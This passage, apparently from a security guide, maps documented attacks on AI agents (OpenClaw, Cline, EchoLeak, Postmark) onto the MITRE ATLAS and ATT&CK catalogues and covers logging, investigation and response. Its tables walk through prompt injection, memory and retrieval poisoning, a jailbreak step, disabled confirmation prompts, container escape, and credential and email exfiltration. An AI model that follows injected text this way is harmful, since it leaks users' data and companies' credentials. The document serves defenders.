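No older ATT&CK technique covers the whole method. An analyst could use Web Service (T1102) if the commands come from a legitimate website, and Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) for any shell commands the agent runs, but neither covers the model's role in connecting the two. One of the AI-focused techniques MITRE added in v20 may fit better. In July 2026, MITRE graded AML.T0096 as Realized and AML.T0108 as Demonstrated, so by then it had recorded a real attacker using an AI service as a relay but not one using a victim's agent this way.

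### Why clearing one side is not enough

Suppose the attacker in the support-agent example has left two footholds. One is an entry in the agent's memory that makes the agent fetch its role's credentials and send them to an outside address. The other is a new cloud account, disguised as a backup service's account, with permission to change the agent's configuration.

The company's cloud team notices the stolen credentials and revokes them, then finds the new account in the audit log and deletes it. This cleans the cloud account, but nobody has checked the agent's memory. The agent automatically gets fresh credentials because it needs them to work. When a later ticket brings the planted entry back into the context window, the agent sends those credentials out too. If this happened in 5% of sessions, about the highest rate Yang and colleagues found with a full memory, the attacker would have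 to wait for 20 tickets on average, which a busy support desk could handle in a morning.

Now suppose the team that runs the agent responds instead. It wipes the memory, restores the original system prompt and restarts the agent. The agent behaves properly, and a test with the original malicious ticket finds nothing wrong. But the attacker still has the cloud account. They log in, add a poisoned document store to the agent's knowledge sources and wait for the agent to read from it. They do not need to inject another prompt through the ticket form, so a better filter there would not stop them.

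Each team could truthfully report that it had removed everything it found. To end the attack, the company has to remove both footholds before it lets the agent work again. It can also make it harder for an attacker to use one foothold to restore the other. If the agent's tools cannot reach the metadata service, a poisoned memory cannot make them collect new credentials from it. If only a separate deployment system can change the agent's configuration, an intruder with an ordinary administrator's account cannot edit it directly.

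## Documented attacks mapped in both catalogues

Published accounts of a few attacks on agents are detailed enough to map every step. Two of the four examples here are researchers' demonstrations. One team took over the personal agent OpenClaw through a web page, and another got private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email. In the other two, which are real attacks, someone published an altered version of the coding tool Cline, and someone else stole companies' emails through a fake tool for the email service Postmark.

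Each table starts when the attacker's text or code reaches the victim. The tables leave out preparation, such as registering a domain, and MITRE's entries on the resulting harm. MITRE chose the ATLAS identifiers for every attack except Cline, which had no ATLAS case study in July 2026. The ATT&CK identifiers are the closest matches in v19, and another analyst might choose differently. "None before v20" marks steps that ATT&CK's new prompt-injection entry may now cover.

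A step counts as covered by ATT&CK only if an ATT&CK technique fully describes it without mentioning a model. The first step that meets this condition is the attack's first conventional step.

### OpenClaw: taking over an agent through a web page

OpenClaw, formerly called ClawdBot, is an agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. On 9 February, Sundar (2026) announced in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that MITRE had analysed OpenClaw "incidents" and identified the "chokepoint techniques" attackers rely on. ATLAS has four OpenClaw case studies, all added on 6 February. MITRE marks all four as exercises, so they show what researchers chose to try.

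In the longest of them (AML.CS0051), researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page that looked like an official OpenClaw resource and contained instructions for the agent.

| Step (demonstration) | ATLAS | ATT&CK | MITRE's step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw fetches the page for its user | Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) | None; T1189 covers attacks on the browser | 9 |
| The model follows the page's instructions | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | None before v20 | 10 |
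| Text that imitates the model's own reasoning gets past its safety training | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | None | 11 |
| The agent downloads and runs a script with its shell tool | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) | 12 |
| The script adds instructions to a settings file that OpenClaw copies into its system prompt | Changed agent configuration (AML.T0081) | None close | 13 |
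| The model follows the altered system prompt | Direct prompt injection (AML.T0051.000) | None before v20 | 14 |
| The instructions affect every new conversation | Poisoned thread (AML.T0080.001) | None | 15 |
| When the user greets the agent, it fetches commands from the researchers' server and runs them | AI Agent (AML.T0108) | None for the whole step | 16 |

The shell script is the first conventional step. It changes what the model will read next, and the remaining steps depend on the model again. An analyst who switched from ATLAS to ATT&CK at that point and never switched back would lose track of the attack halfway through.

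An analyst using only ATT&CK would see a shell command, an edit to a text file and some web requests. They would probably delete the script, but might not realise that the agent was now taking instructions from the edited file. With only ATLAS, the analyst would miss little of the attack itself, but the ATT&CK identifier is still useful because many companies already have detection rules for suspicious shell commands.

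The four case studies also provide a rough check on the chokepoint idea. Three of them include both a prompt injection and AI Agent Tool Invocation, so limiting what an injected agent can do with its tools would help against all three. The fourth (AML.CS0050) includes neither, and a better prompt-injection filter would not have stopped it. In that demonstration, the victim clicked a link, and a script in the victim's browser stole OpenClaw's access token. The script then used the token to switch off the agent's confirmation prompts, get out of the agent's container and run commands on the computer.

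Confirmation prompts can also fail when they are switched on. In AML.CS0049, a researcher published a poisoned add-on for the agent, and 16 people downloaded and ran it within eight hours. The coding agent Claude Code asked for permission before running the add-on's command, but the command contacted a web address that resembled the add-on site's real one. Although the people who ran the add-on were real users, MITRE calls this an exercise, presumably because the researcher only warned them and did no harm.

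### Cline: from an issue title to a publishing token

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up an automated job in which Claude sorted new issues (bug reports and requests) on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while handling it. Khan found this weakness and reported it on 1 January (*Clinejection*, 2026). According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline did not act until Khan published the details on 9 February, when it removed the job within 30 minutes.

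The sorting job had few permissions. It could read the code and write to issues, but it could not publish a release. Automated jobs reuse cached files to save time, and the sorting job shared a cache with the nightly release job, which held the publishing tokens. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could fill the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, making GitHub discard the legitimate files, and then put altered ones in their place.

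| Step (real attack; the first three steps are probable) | ATLAS | ATT&CK | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in an issue title reach Claude | Text in a public-facing application (AML.T0093) | None close | Khan, tested on a copy |
| Claude follows them | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | None before v20 | Khan, tested on a copy |
| Claude installs a package that runs the attacker's code | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) | Khan, tested on a copy |
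| The code alters cached files, which the nightly release job then runs | None | Taint Shared Content (T1080) | Khan, from signs in Cline's real logs |
| The attacker takes a publishing token | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055) | Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | Cline confirms the token's exposure |
| The attacker uses the token on npm, a public registry of software packages | Application Access Token (AML.T0091.000) | Application Access Token (T1550.001) | Cline |
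| The attacker publishes an altered version of Cline | AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010.001) | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) | Cline |
| Developers install it, and an added script installs OpenClaw | User Execution (AML.T0011.001) | User Execution (T1204) | Cline |

The final step of this attack is certain. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used an exposed npm token to publish version 2.3.0. Cline had tried to revoke its tokens after Khan's disclosure but had deleted the wrong one. The npm page the team used to check its work showed no active tokens.

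How the attack began is less certain. In an update reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he ran the injection only on a copy of the project, not on Cline's own repository. In Cline's public logs, Khan found failures between 31 January and 3 February that suggest someone had poisoned the cache. Khan calls the sorting job "the most obvious path" for that attacker but does not treat it as proven. Cline describes the flaw and the stolen token but does not explicitly say that the flaw led to the theft.

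A newsletter article, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, attributes the theft with high confidence to a GitHub user called "glthub-actions", who found Khan's public test repository and used injected issue titles on 27 January, four days before the earliest failure on Khan's list. The two accounts can both be right, because the failures Khan describes appear when the poisoning goes wrong, and a successful attempt might have left none. This can reasonably be called a real attack that probably began with prompt injection.

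The altered package was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites a security blog's figure of about 4,000 downloads. Downloads are not the same as affected machines, since build servers also download packages, often repeatedly. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the script worked on some computers.

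OpenClaw can pose a security risk, although Cline describes it as legitimate software that poses none. In another ATLAS case study (AML.CS0048), a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, some with no login, and read stored keys for services such as Slack and Telegram. But the added script only installed OpenClaw, and nothing in Cline's account suggests that it started the agent, so mapping this step to Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103) would overstate what happened.

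An analyst using only ATLAS would have no identifier for the lateral movement from the sorting job to the release job, which turned control of a minor helper into control of the product. An analyst using only ATT&CK would start from an unexplained shell command. They might separate the caches and replace the tokens but still let an agent with shell access read text from strangers.

Cline fixed both parts by removing the AI sorting job, ending the use of caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and giving up long-lived npm tokens. Khan had also pointed out that the nightly tokens could publish full releases, so keeping the two kinds of release separate would have limited the damage even after a theft.

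### EchoLeak: data theft without lateral movement

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in 2025 and showed that a single email could make Copilot leak private data. Microsoft has fixed it, and MITRE notes in its case study (AML.CS0059) that there is no evidence that real attackers used it.

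| Step (demonstration) | ATLAS | ATT&CK | MITRE's step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers email a Microsoft 365 user | Text in a public-facing application (AML.T0093) | None; Phishing (T1566) targets a person | 3 |
| The instructions look like ordinary business text | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) | None | 4 |
| Copilot's searchable store takes in the email automatically | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | None | 5 |
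| The user asks Copilot a question, and it retrieves the email and follows it | Triggered prompt injection (AML.T0051.002) | None before v20 | 6 |
| Copilot collects sensitive emails or files | Data from AI services (AML.T0085.000) | Data from Information Repositories (T1213) | 7 |
| Copilot's answer conceals the email's role and uses a link format that the filter misses | Manipulated output (AML.T0067) | None | 8 |
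| The user's program automatically loads an image whose address contains the data | Response rendering (AML.T0077) | None | 9 |
| The request passes through a permitted Microsoft Teams address to the researchers' server | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) | Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | 10 |

MITRE lists no lateral movement for the Copilot attack. The researchers did not need any because Copilot could already read everything the user could, and they only had to hijack one answer. Changing the user's password would not have helped, because the attack did not involve stealing it.

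People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click anything in it. But the attack works only if the victim uses Copilot and Copilot retrieves the email, so an employee who never used Copilot would not have been at risk from this route.

An analyst with only ATT&CK would have identifiers for the collection and the final transfer, but nothing to connect them. In ordinary logs, the collection could look like a user reading their own files, and the transfer like a request to Microsoft. ATLAS describes the whole sequence. The ATT&CK match for the last step is useful mainly because it points to a conventional weakness. Microsoft's rules restricted where the program could load images from but trusted a Teams address that would fetch content from elsewhere.

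### Postmark: a poisoned tool and no prompt injection

The Postmark attack (AML.CS0053) had real victims. Postmark sends emails on behalf of companies. An unknown attacker registered the npm package name "postmark-mcp", which Postmark had not claimed, and published a working tool that let agents send email through the service. Once the tool had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a version that secretly sent them a copy of every email.

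| Step (real attack) | ATLAS | ATT&CK | MITRE's step numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt a tool that appears to come from Postmark | Impersonation (AML.T0073) | Impersonation (T1656, which v19 may have renumbered) | 0 |
| The attacker alters the tool after it becomes popular, and users upgrade | Delayed supply-chain attack (AML.T0109) and AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010.005) | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) | 3, 4 |
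| Agents call the altered tool | Tool poisoning through code (AML.T0110.001) and User Execution (AML.T0011.002) | User Execution (T1204) | 5, 6 |
| The tool sends a copy of each email to the attacker | Exfiltration through an agent's tool (AML.T0086) | Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048) | 7 |

The agents sent the emails they were supposed to send, and the package they used leaked them without anyone misleading a model. An ordinary program using the same package would have leaked them too.

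ATT&CK alone would therefore have been enough to understand the theft. Without ATLAS, though, an analyst might miss places to search for the package, since employees may connect tools to their agents without telling the people who keep the company's list of approved software. An analyst who used only ATLAS might treat the case as an AI problem and look for malicious text, although the company's existing supply-chain procedures would fit better.

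### How much each catalogue covers

| Case | Kind of evidence | Steps | Only ATLAS | Only ATT&CK | Both | First conventional step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Demonstration | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 | Step 4 |
| Cline | Real attack, entry probable | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Step 3 |
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 | Step 5 |
| Postmark | Real attack | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Step 1 |
| Total | | 28 | 15 | 1 | 12 | |

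If ATT&CK v20's prompt-injection entry covers attacks on agents, four steps move from "Only ATLAS" to "Both", and the totals become 11, 1 and 16.

Only one step falls under "Only ATT&CK", which makes ATLAS look more complete than it is. Three of the four mappings come from ATLAS case studies, in which MITRE records each step under an ATLAS technique, so steps without a matching technique are likely to be missing. The one step that ATLAS lacks comes from Cline, the only case mapped from independent accounts. Mapping more attacks from independent accounts would probably reveal more gaps.

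The two real attacks are also more conventional than the two demonstrations. Nine of their 12 steps appear in both catalogues, compared with three of 16 in the demonstrations. Four hand-picked cases cannot establish a general rule, but the difference makes sense because thieves use whatever works, whereas researchers who study agents look for new behaviour.

An attack can also begin with a stolen credential and a supply-chain compromise, and involve a model only in its last steps. In July 2025, a GitHub user found a token with excessive permissions and used it to add code to Amazon Q, a coding assistant (AML.CS0047). The code was meant to start an agent on developers' machines and tell it to delete their files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version on 17 July and had withdrawn it by 25 July.

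According to Amazon, a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. MITRE reports this in its summary of the case, but its list of steps still includes the data deletion as if it had happened. A reader who counts techniques from the list alone will record a real attacker's failed attempt to destroy data through an agent as a success.

### The promptware kill chain

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, examined a larger set of attacks. They argue that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malware, which they call promptware, and divide it into seven stages. A kill chain is a model of an attack as a series of stages, any of which a defender might interrupt. The paper dates from January 2026 and covers 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 onwards. Its table of incidents gives these totals:

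| Stage | Meaning in the paper | Incidents that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege Escalation | A jailbreak gets past the model's restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text makes the model explore what it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives in memory or in stored data | 17 |
| Command and Control | The agent fetches new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
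| Lateral Movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or systems | 11 |
| Actions on Objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data | 36 |

This framework's names resemble ATT&CK's tactics but sometimes mean something else. In ATT&CK, privilege escalation gives the attacker higher permissions on a computer or network. Here it refers to a jailbreak, which only makes the AI model more likely to use the permissions it already has. Reconnaissance comes before an intrusion in ATT&CK but after initial access in this framework. Automatically converting one set of names into the other can therefore mislabel steps of an attack.

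The paper's detailed table shows that 22 of the 36 attacks had at least four stages: none of the three from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No attack reached six stages. The abstract rounds the total of 22 down to "at least twenty-one", while the introduction gives at least fifteen. The figures are easy to confuse because 21 is also the number of incidents in the last period.

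An attack can reach four stages fairly easily. All 36 attacks have the first and last stages by definition, and 33 also have a jailbreak, so most need only one more. EchoLeak reaches four because its email stayed in Copilot's searchable store, which counts as persistence, although an undeleted email is a weaker foothold than a hidden administrator account.

The definition of lateral movement is broad too. In four of the 11 attacks that reached this stage, the agent misused its existing permissions, for example to open other applications on the same device. Others involved text that copied itself between email assistants, code repositories or connected applications. No label in the table refers to a move into another cloud account.

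Some attacks that end in a conventional intrusion also score low on the promptware model. In two demonstrations, against Anthropic's computer-use agent and the coding agent Devin, a prompt injection led to the installation of ordinary remote-control malware. Brodt and colleagues count only three stages in each, because persistence and remote control then worked without the language model. The low count makes such attacks look simple, though they matter most to anyone using both catalogues.

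Brodt and colleagues describe the 36 cases as "prominent", which is a judgement rather than a sampling method, so the rise from 2023 to 2026 may partly reflect which attacks get attention. Tricking a chatbot with a web page was news in 2023, but by 2026 a researcher would have needed a longer attack to stand out. The rise is good evidence that longer attacks have become possible, but weaker evidence that typical attacks have become longer.

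### How many complete chains are real

Among the 31 newest case studies in the July 2026 release of ATLAS, MITRE marks seven as incidents and 24 as exercises.

None of the seven cases includes a successful prompt injection against a victim's own agent. Two are the Postmark and Amazon Q attacks. In SesameOp, the malware used an AI service only to pass messages, and Storm-2139 used stolen keys to generate forbidden images. In another case, malware used a language model to write its commands, and in another, three AI companies trained models on Claude's answers. The seventh, which came closest, was a malware prototype containing a prompt injection meant to fool AI-based detectors, but the injection failed on every model that the security company Check Point tried.

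These sources therefore contain no confirmed case in which a real attacker went from an injected prompt to another cloud account. In the nearest case, Cline, the attacker probably began with an injection and moved between two automated jobs, but ended up in a package registry instead of a cloud account. Any real attack behind ATT&CK v20's new prompt-injection entry may not have reached a cloud account either.

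Researchers rarely publish attacks that fail, so a reader of case studies will overestimate how often attacks on agents succeed. Many of the researchers work for companies that sell protection for agents and have an interest in dramatic results, although the vendors of the affected products have confirmed and fixed many of the flaws they found.

Another bias makes real attack chains look rarer than they are. Researchers usually stop before the conventional part of an attack, because they have already proved their point and going further could mean entering someone else's account. Khan, for example, tested the injection on a copy and never tried to steal Cline's tokens.

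Victims' reports are incomplete as well. Outsiders could reconstruct much of the Cline attack because the project's issues, build logs and packages were public. If a company's private support agent leaked a cloud credential, there would be no such public record, and the company might have no duty to publish anything. It might not know how the attack began. If it had not kept the text its agent read, its investigators would probably record an ordinary theft of credentials.

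## Detection, response and testing with both catalogues

A company can trace an intrusion in its cloud account back to an injected document only if it was already logging both its cloud activity and what the agent read and did. Companies commonly collect logs that show most of ATT&CK's cloud techniques, but many of the agent techniques in ATLAS appear only in the agent's logs, which a company may have to set up itself.

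### What each record shows

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and retrieved content | The text in the model's context window and where each part came from | Whether a requested action took place |
| Tool-call traces | Each tool the agent called, in order, with inputs and results | Anything a poisoned tool did secretly |
| Identity logs | Logins, new tokens and the accounts that requested them | Much of what happens after a token is issued |
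| Cloud audit logs | Requests to the management API, with identity, time and address | The text behind a request and, by default on Amazon's cloud, reads of individual stored files |
| Host telemetry | Programs, file changes and network connections on the agent's machine | Which ticket the agent was handling |

ATLAS's AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) covers the first two. Conventional evidence is a poor substitute for them. As the cloud security vendor ARMO points out, a disk image shows which containers ran but not whether the agent was acting on poisoned context.

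The records should go to a separate store that the agent's identity can add to but not delete from. Otherwise, an attacker who controls an agent that has a shell tool can erase them.

Prompt records are also a risk because they contain whatever customers wrote. The *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a guide from the security company Intrinsec, treats leaks through logs and transcripts as a separate threat and lists two real incidents. The records may also contain the attacker's instructions, which an AI assistant may follow if analysts use one to search the records. That assistant should therefore have no tools that can change anything or send data out.

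### Why the audit log can look normal

When a support agent hijacked by prompt injection calls the management API, it uses a valid token, connects from its usual address and requests an action its role permits, so it passes the provider's checks on all three.

The same problem arises in conventional intrusions. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense uses the term "ambiguous technique" for behaviour whose visible traces are not enough to tell whether the intent is malicious or benign. It advises analysts to use context, such as the events before and after the behaviour.

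Context can be more useful for judging an agent's activity than an employee's, because many agents have a narrow job. A support agent that looks up orders and sends replies has no reason to list every role in the cloud account, so even one such request deserves an alert, even if the agent's role allows it. But if an attacker makes the agent email one customer's record to another, the audit log shows nothing unusual. To detect this, the company would have to compare the recipient's address in the tool-call trace with the customer's address on the ticket.

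The Center also has a method for choosing which logs to collect. It scores each source on how precise its data is, how much data it produces and how quickly the data arrives. For a given technique, it also scores how hard the source is to evade, how many ways of carrying out the technique the source reveals and how much context it adds. The Center leaves cost out of the score because cost varies so much between teams.

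By these measures, tool-call traces are probably the best data source for a company with agents to add first. They are precise and arrive quickly, and an attacker who works through the agent's tools can't avoid leaving them. They don't help once the attacker uses the agent's credentials elsewhere, so the company also needs the cloud audit log.

### Joining the records

Three fields connect the records: the agent's identity, a session or trace number, and the time. The identity narrows the search to one agent, but a busy agent may handle many tickets under the same identity. Time alone is often too imprecise. If an agent runs 30 sessions at once and each makes a tool call every ten seconds, the agent makes three calls a second. If the clocks on two systems may differ by two seconds in either direction, about 12 calls could match a given entry in the audit log.

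A trace number can reduce the 12 to one, but only if it appears in both records. On Amazon's cloud, a program that requests temporary credentials for a role can name the session, and CloudTrail includes that name in later entries. The agent's program can therefore request separate credentials for each ticket and use the trace number as the session name. A virtual machine's default credentials don't allow this because their session name is the machine's identifier, so every ticket looks the same.

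An attacker who takes on a second role can choose a new session name, but Amazon's source identity field carries over from one role to the next. If the agent's program sets this field at the start, the finance account's log will still point to the support agent.

Teams should test the join before they need it. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes. The logs were arriving and the search tool was working, but proxy logs do not contain file hashes, so the search could not have found anything. A team can avoid this by picking an ordinary request from the audit log and trying to find the ticket behind it.

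### Tracing a role change back to a document

Suppose the support agent runs in the account described earlier, where its role can take on the finance team's role. At 02:40 one night, an alert reports that somebody has given administrator rights to an account that looks like a backup service. The investigators work backwards:

| Record | What they find | Technique | What they lose without the record |
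|---|---|---|---|
| Finance account's audit log | The finance role made the change from an unfamiliar address | Additional Cloud Roles (T1098.003) | Who made the change, and when |
| Both accounts' audit logs | The support agent's role requested the finance role at 02:31, from the same address | Application Access Token (T1550.001) | The link to the agent; they may suspect the finance team |
| Host telemetry | At 02:12 the agent's program contacted the metadata service, then an outside server | Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005) | How the credentials left the machine |
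| Tool-call trace | One session used a web tool to fetch the credentials and send them out | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) and exfiltration through a tool (AML.T0086) | The means to tell a misled agent from malware on its machine |
| Prompts and retrieved content | That session's context included a PDF with instructions to do this | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Why the agent did it, and which document to remove |
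| Document store's history | A customer attached the PDF to a ticket 19 days earlier, and the agent's search index took it in | Text in a public-facing application (AML.T0093) and RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Which customer account to block, and what else it uploaded |

The first three rows need only ATT&CK and the last three need ATLAS. An investigator with good cloud logs but no agent records would stop at the third row with an accurate account of a credential theft. The company could revoke the credentials and delete the new administrator account, but the PDF would remain in the index.

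Host telemetry is the hardest record to connect to the next one. CloudTrail does not record requests to the metadata service, and network connections usually carry no trace ID, so investigators have to match host telemetry to the tool-call trace by time. They can avoid this if the agent's program records the trace ID in its own log of outgoing connections.

The investigators then need to search forwards for every other session that retrieved the PDF. If the company keeps prompts for only 14 days, the first five of the 19 days are missing. Amazon keeps management events for 90 days by default, which is a reasonable minimum for prompts too. Prompts need little storage. An agent that handles 2,000 tickets a day, each with 30,000 tokens of text at about four bytes a token, produces 240 MB a day, or about 88 GB a year, if the program saves each piece of text once instead of at every step.

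Finding the PDF in the context window doesn't prove that it caused the tool call. To test this, the investigators can rerun the session with and without the PDF in an isolated copy with fake tools. If the agent tries to fetch credentials in six of 20 runs with the PDF and none of 20 without it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The reruns need the same model version, system prompt and settings, so the company should record those as well.

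Asking the agent to explain what it did is less useful, because a model can write a plausible explanation without reliable access to what caused its earlier output. AI Investigations (2026), a set of playbooks without a named author, warns that an early answer can also contaminate the record and the investigators' memory of events.

### An order for response

If nobody is still using stolen credentials, the following order is sensible:

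1. Stop the agent by pausing its program and holding new tickets.
2. Copy its context, memory, settings and recent tool results.
3. Revoke every token that the agent held or could have requested.
4. Search the cloud account for new users, keys, roles and triggered functions.
5. Clean the agent's memory, settings and tools, and remove the document that carried the injection.
6. Test the agent and restart it with new credentials.

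Pausing the agent is better than shutting it down because its current context may exist only in the running program. The team should check beforehand what its hosting software does with a paused program, since some systems treat it as crashed and replace it. The team should also switch the memory store to read-only, because a routine update may otherwise overwrite evidence.

Amazon's temporary credentials stay valid until they expire, so to revoke them the company has to add a rule that denies requests made with them. The usual rule blocks all of a role's sessions that began before a chosen time, which also interrupts legitimate work. A narrower rule can block a single session, for example by its name or source identity, but the team has to know which session to block. Blocking the support agent's role does not end a session that the attacker has already opened under the finance role.

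The team searches for new accounts before cleaning because an attacker with cloud access can undo the cleaning, as in the earlier example of two footholds. For the same reason, the team should not restart the agent until both searches are complete. Before the restart, the team should give the original PDF to an isolated copy of the agent and then run several later sessions, because the planted text may not take effect until one of those sessions.

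Published guidance differs on the first three steps. AI Investigations recommends revoking the agent's credentials, then suspending the program, and then collecting evidence, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) puts disabling tools and isolating systems under containment in its summary and leaves rotating keys until eradication and recovery, but its quick-start table lists revoking leaked keys under containment. ARMO recommends preserving six kinds of evidence before containment.

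In the support-agent case, AI Investigations gives the better order. The attacker is using the credentials from another computer, so pausing the agent would not slow them down, and copying files first would give them more time to create accounts. If the attacker can act only through the agent, pausing it stops the attack and keeps the evidence intact. Two people can also do both jobs at once, which removes most of the disagreement.

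The response also depends on the kind of incident. For prompt injection, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends blocking the malicious document, email or address and adding temporary safeguards such as human approval. For misuse of tools, it recommends disabling the tools or making them read-only, and revoking or replacing tokens. This advice suits the first hour, when the team knows what happened but not why. In an attack like the one in the table, the company would need both sets of measures.

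Stopping the whole agent can be very disruptive if thousands of customers depend on it. Wise's *AI Incident Response*, a guide from the agent-security vendor Zenity, says that session controls are often enough but that shared credentials complicate this. A workable rule is to stop only the affected session if the agent has no shared memory and each session has its own credentials. Without that separation, other sessions may already be affected.

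Such choices are easier to make in advance. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, says that understanding an AI failure can take weeks and that every system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment. The plan should name who makes decisions and give guidance on when to watch an attacker and when to intervene. Watching may reveal other footholds, but it is hard to justify while an agent with access to customer data keeps running.

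US government guidance does not settle whether to collect evidence or shut down unwanted activity first. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, lists evidence collection ahead of shutdown but does not present this as a strict sequence. It defines incidents as actions that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take. This excludes prompt injection, although much of the advice would still apply. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed an update to SP 800-61, the institute's main incident-response guide, as future work.

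### Mitigations that still work after an injection

Both catalogues link techniques to mitigations, so a defender who maps an attack to both gets two lists of measures. Some measures, such as Code Signing and User Training, appear in both. ATT&CK's mitigations mostly limit what accounts, programs and networks can do. ATLAS adds measures for models and training data, and several that limit how agents use tools and memory.

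The most valuable measures are those that work even when the model does what the attacker wants:

| Measure | Catalogue entry | What it still prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Privileged Account Management (M1026) and AML.M0026 | Actions outside the agent's job | Misuse of access the job requires |
| Short-lived tokens | Account Use Policies (M1036) is the nearest | Use of a stolen token days later | Quick use, or use through the agent itself |
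| Network limits | Filter Network Traffic (M1037) | Contact with the metadata service or unapproved servers | Theft through an approved service |
| Human approval | AML.M0029 | Risky tool calls that a person recognises as wrong | Calls that look routine to a tired reviewer |

M1026, M1036 and M1037 are ATT&CK mitigations.

These measures limit what a hijacked agent can do, whereas better model training makes hijacking less likely. Suppose injected text hijacks 100 sessions a month. Training that halves the success rate leaves 50, and any of them could reach the finance account. If the company removes the agent's permission to take on the finance role, all 100 hijacks may still happen, but none can reach the finance account that way. Both changes are worthwhile, but removing the permission works regardless of how the attacker words the injected text.

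Short-lived tokens are the weakest of the four against a prepared attacker, who can use a token within seconds of receiving it. They help more if the cloud account also rejects the agent's credentials when they come from outside the company's network. That rule would have stopped the investigated attack at the second row, after the attacker had obtained the credentials but before they could be used. It would not have stopped an attacker who sent every request through the agent.

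Network limits have a similar gap. A support agent has to send email, so a filter that allows email also lets an attacker send data in it. EchoLeak got around a list of approved addresses by using an approved address that fetched content from elsewhere. The list should be short, and the company should check what each approved service can forward.

Some familiar security measures do little to protect the agent itself. Software updates and staff training don't stop a model from following injected text, though training can help the people who approve tool calls. Multi-factor authentication protects the people who administer the cloud account, but an agent's program can't approve a login prompt on a phone.

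### Tools for mapping and testing

ATT&CK Navigator is a free web tool that displays the matrix and lets a team colour and annotate each technique. It saves the result as a small text file called a layer. MITRE's layer for Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, lists each technique the group has used with an identifier, a score, a colour and a comment on the evidence. A defender can lay this over a second layer of their own detections to see which of those techniques they don't cover. MITRE also offers a version of Navigator for ATLAS, but the two matrices stay separate, so neither shows a whole attack on an agent.

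A layer also does not show the order of steps, such as whether AI Agent Tool Invocation came before or after the theft of a token. Attack Flow, another free MITRE tool, shows an attack as a diagram of connected steps. Each step has a field for a technique identifier, which can come from either ATLAS or ATT&CK. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, version 4 helps teams turn evidence from an incident into such diagrams and explain decisions to technical staff and executives. A flow is the better record of an attack that goes back and forth between model and cloud, and a team can still produce layers from it for planning.

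MITRE publishes both catalogues in STIX, a standard machine-readable format for exchanging threat information, so a program that already reads ATT&CK in STIX can load ATLAS techniques with little extra work. The main ATLAS data file is in YAML and has fields, such as maturity and platform, that a team may want. Before relying on a STIX copy, a team should check that it comes from the same release as the YAML file and includes the fields the team needs.

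Testing tools are more advanced for ATT&CK than for ATLAS. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Defenses in Summary* recommends repeated tests with Caldera, MITRE's attack-imitation software, or Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests for individual techniques. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter described early work on testing for ATLAS. MITRE's first scenarios imitate prompt injection against company chatbots and use Ansible, a common tool for automating computer setup, so that testers can swap in different models. Caldera plugins for ATLAS were still only planned at that time.

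Until the two sets of tools are combined, it makes sense to test an attack in two parts. In the first, testers put a harmless instruction in a ticket, such as a request to call a dummy tool, and count how often the agent follows it. In the second, they start with the agent's real credentials and try the conventional attack steps as if an injection had already worked. If testers ran only end-to-end tests with an injection that succeeds 1% of the time, most runs would never reach the cloud stage, and they would learn little about the cloud alarms.

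The first part needs many repetitions. If an attack works 5% of the time, testers need 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Twenty runs without a success are still compatible with a true success rate of almost 14%. The second part needs far fewer runs, because a cloud service responds to the same request in much the same way each time.

### A mapped technique may go undetected

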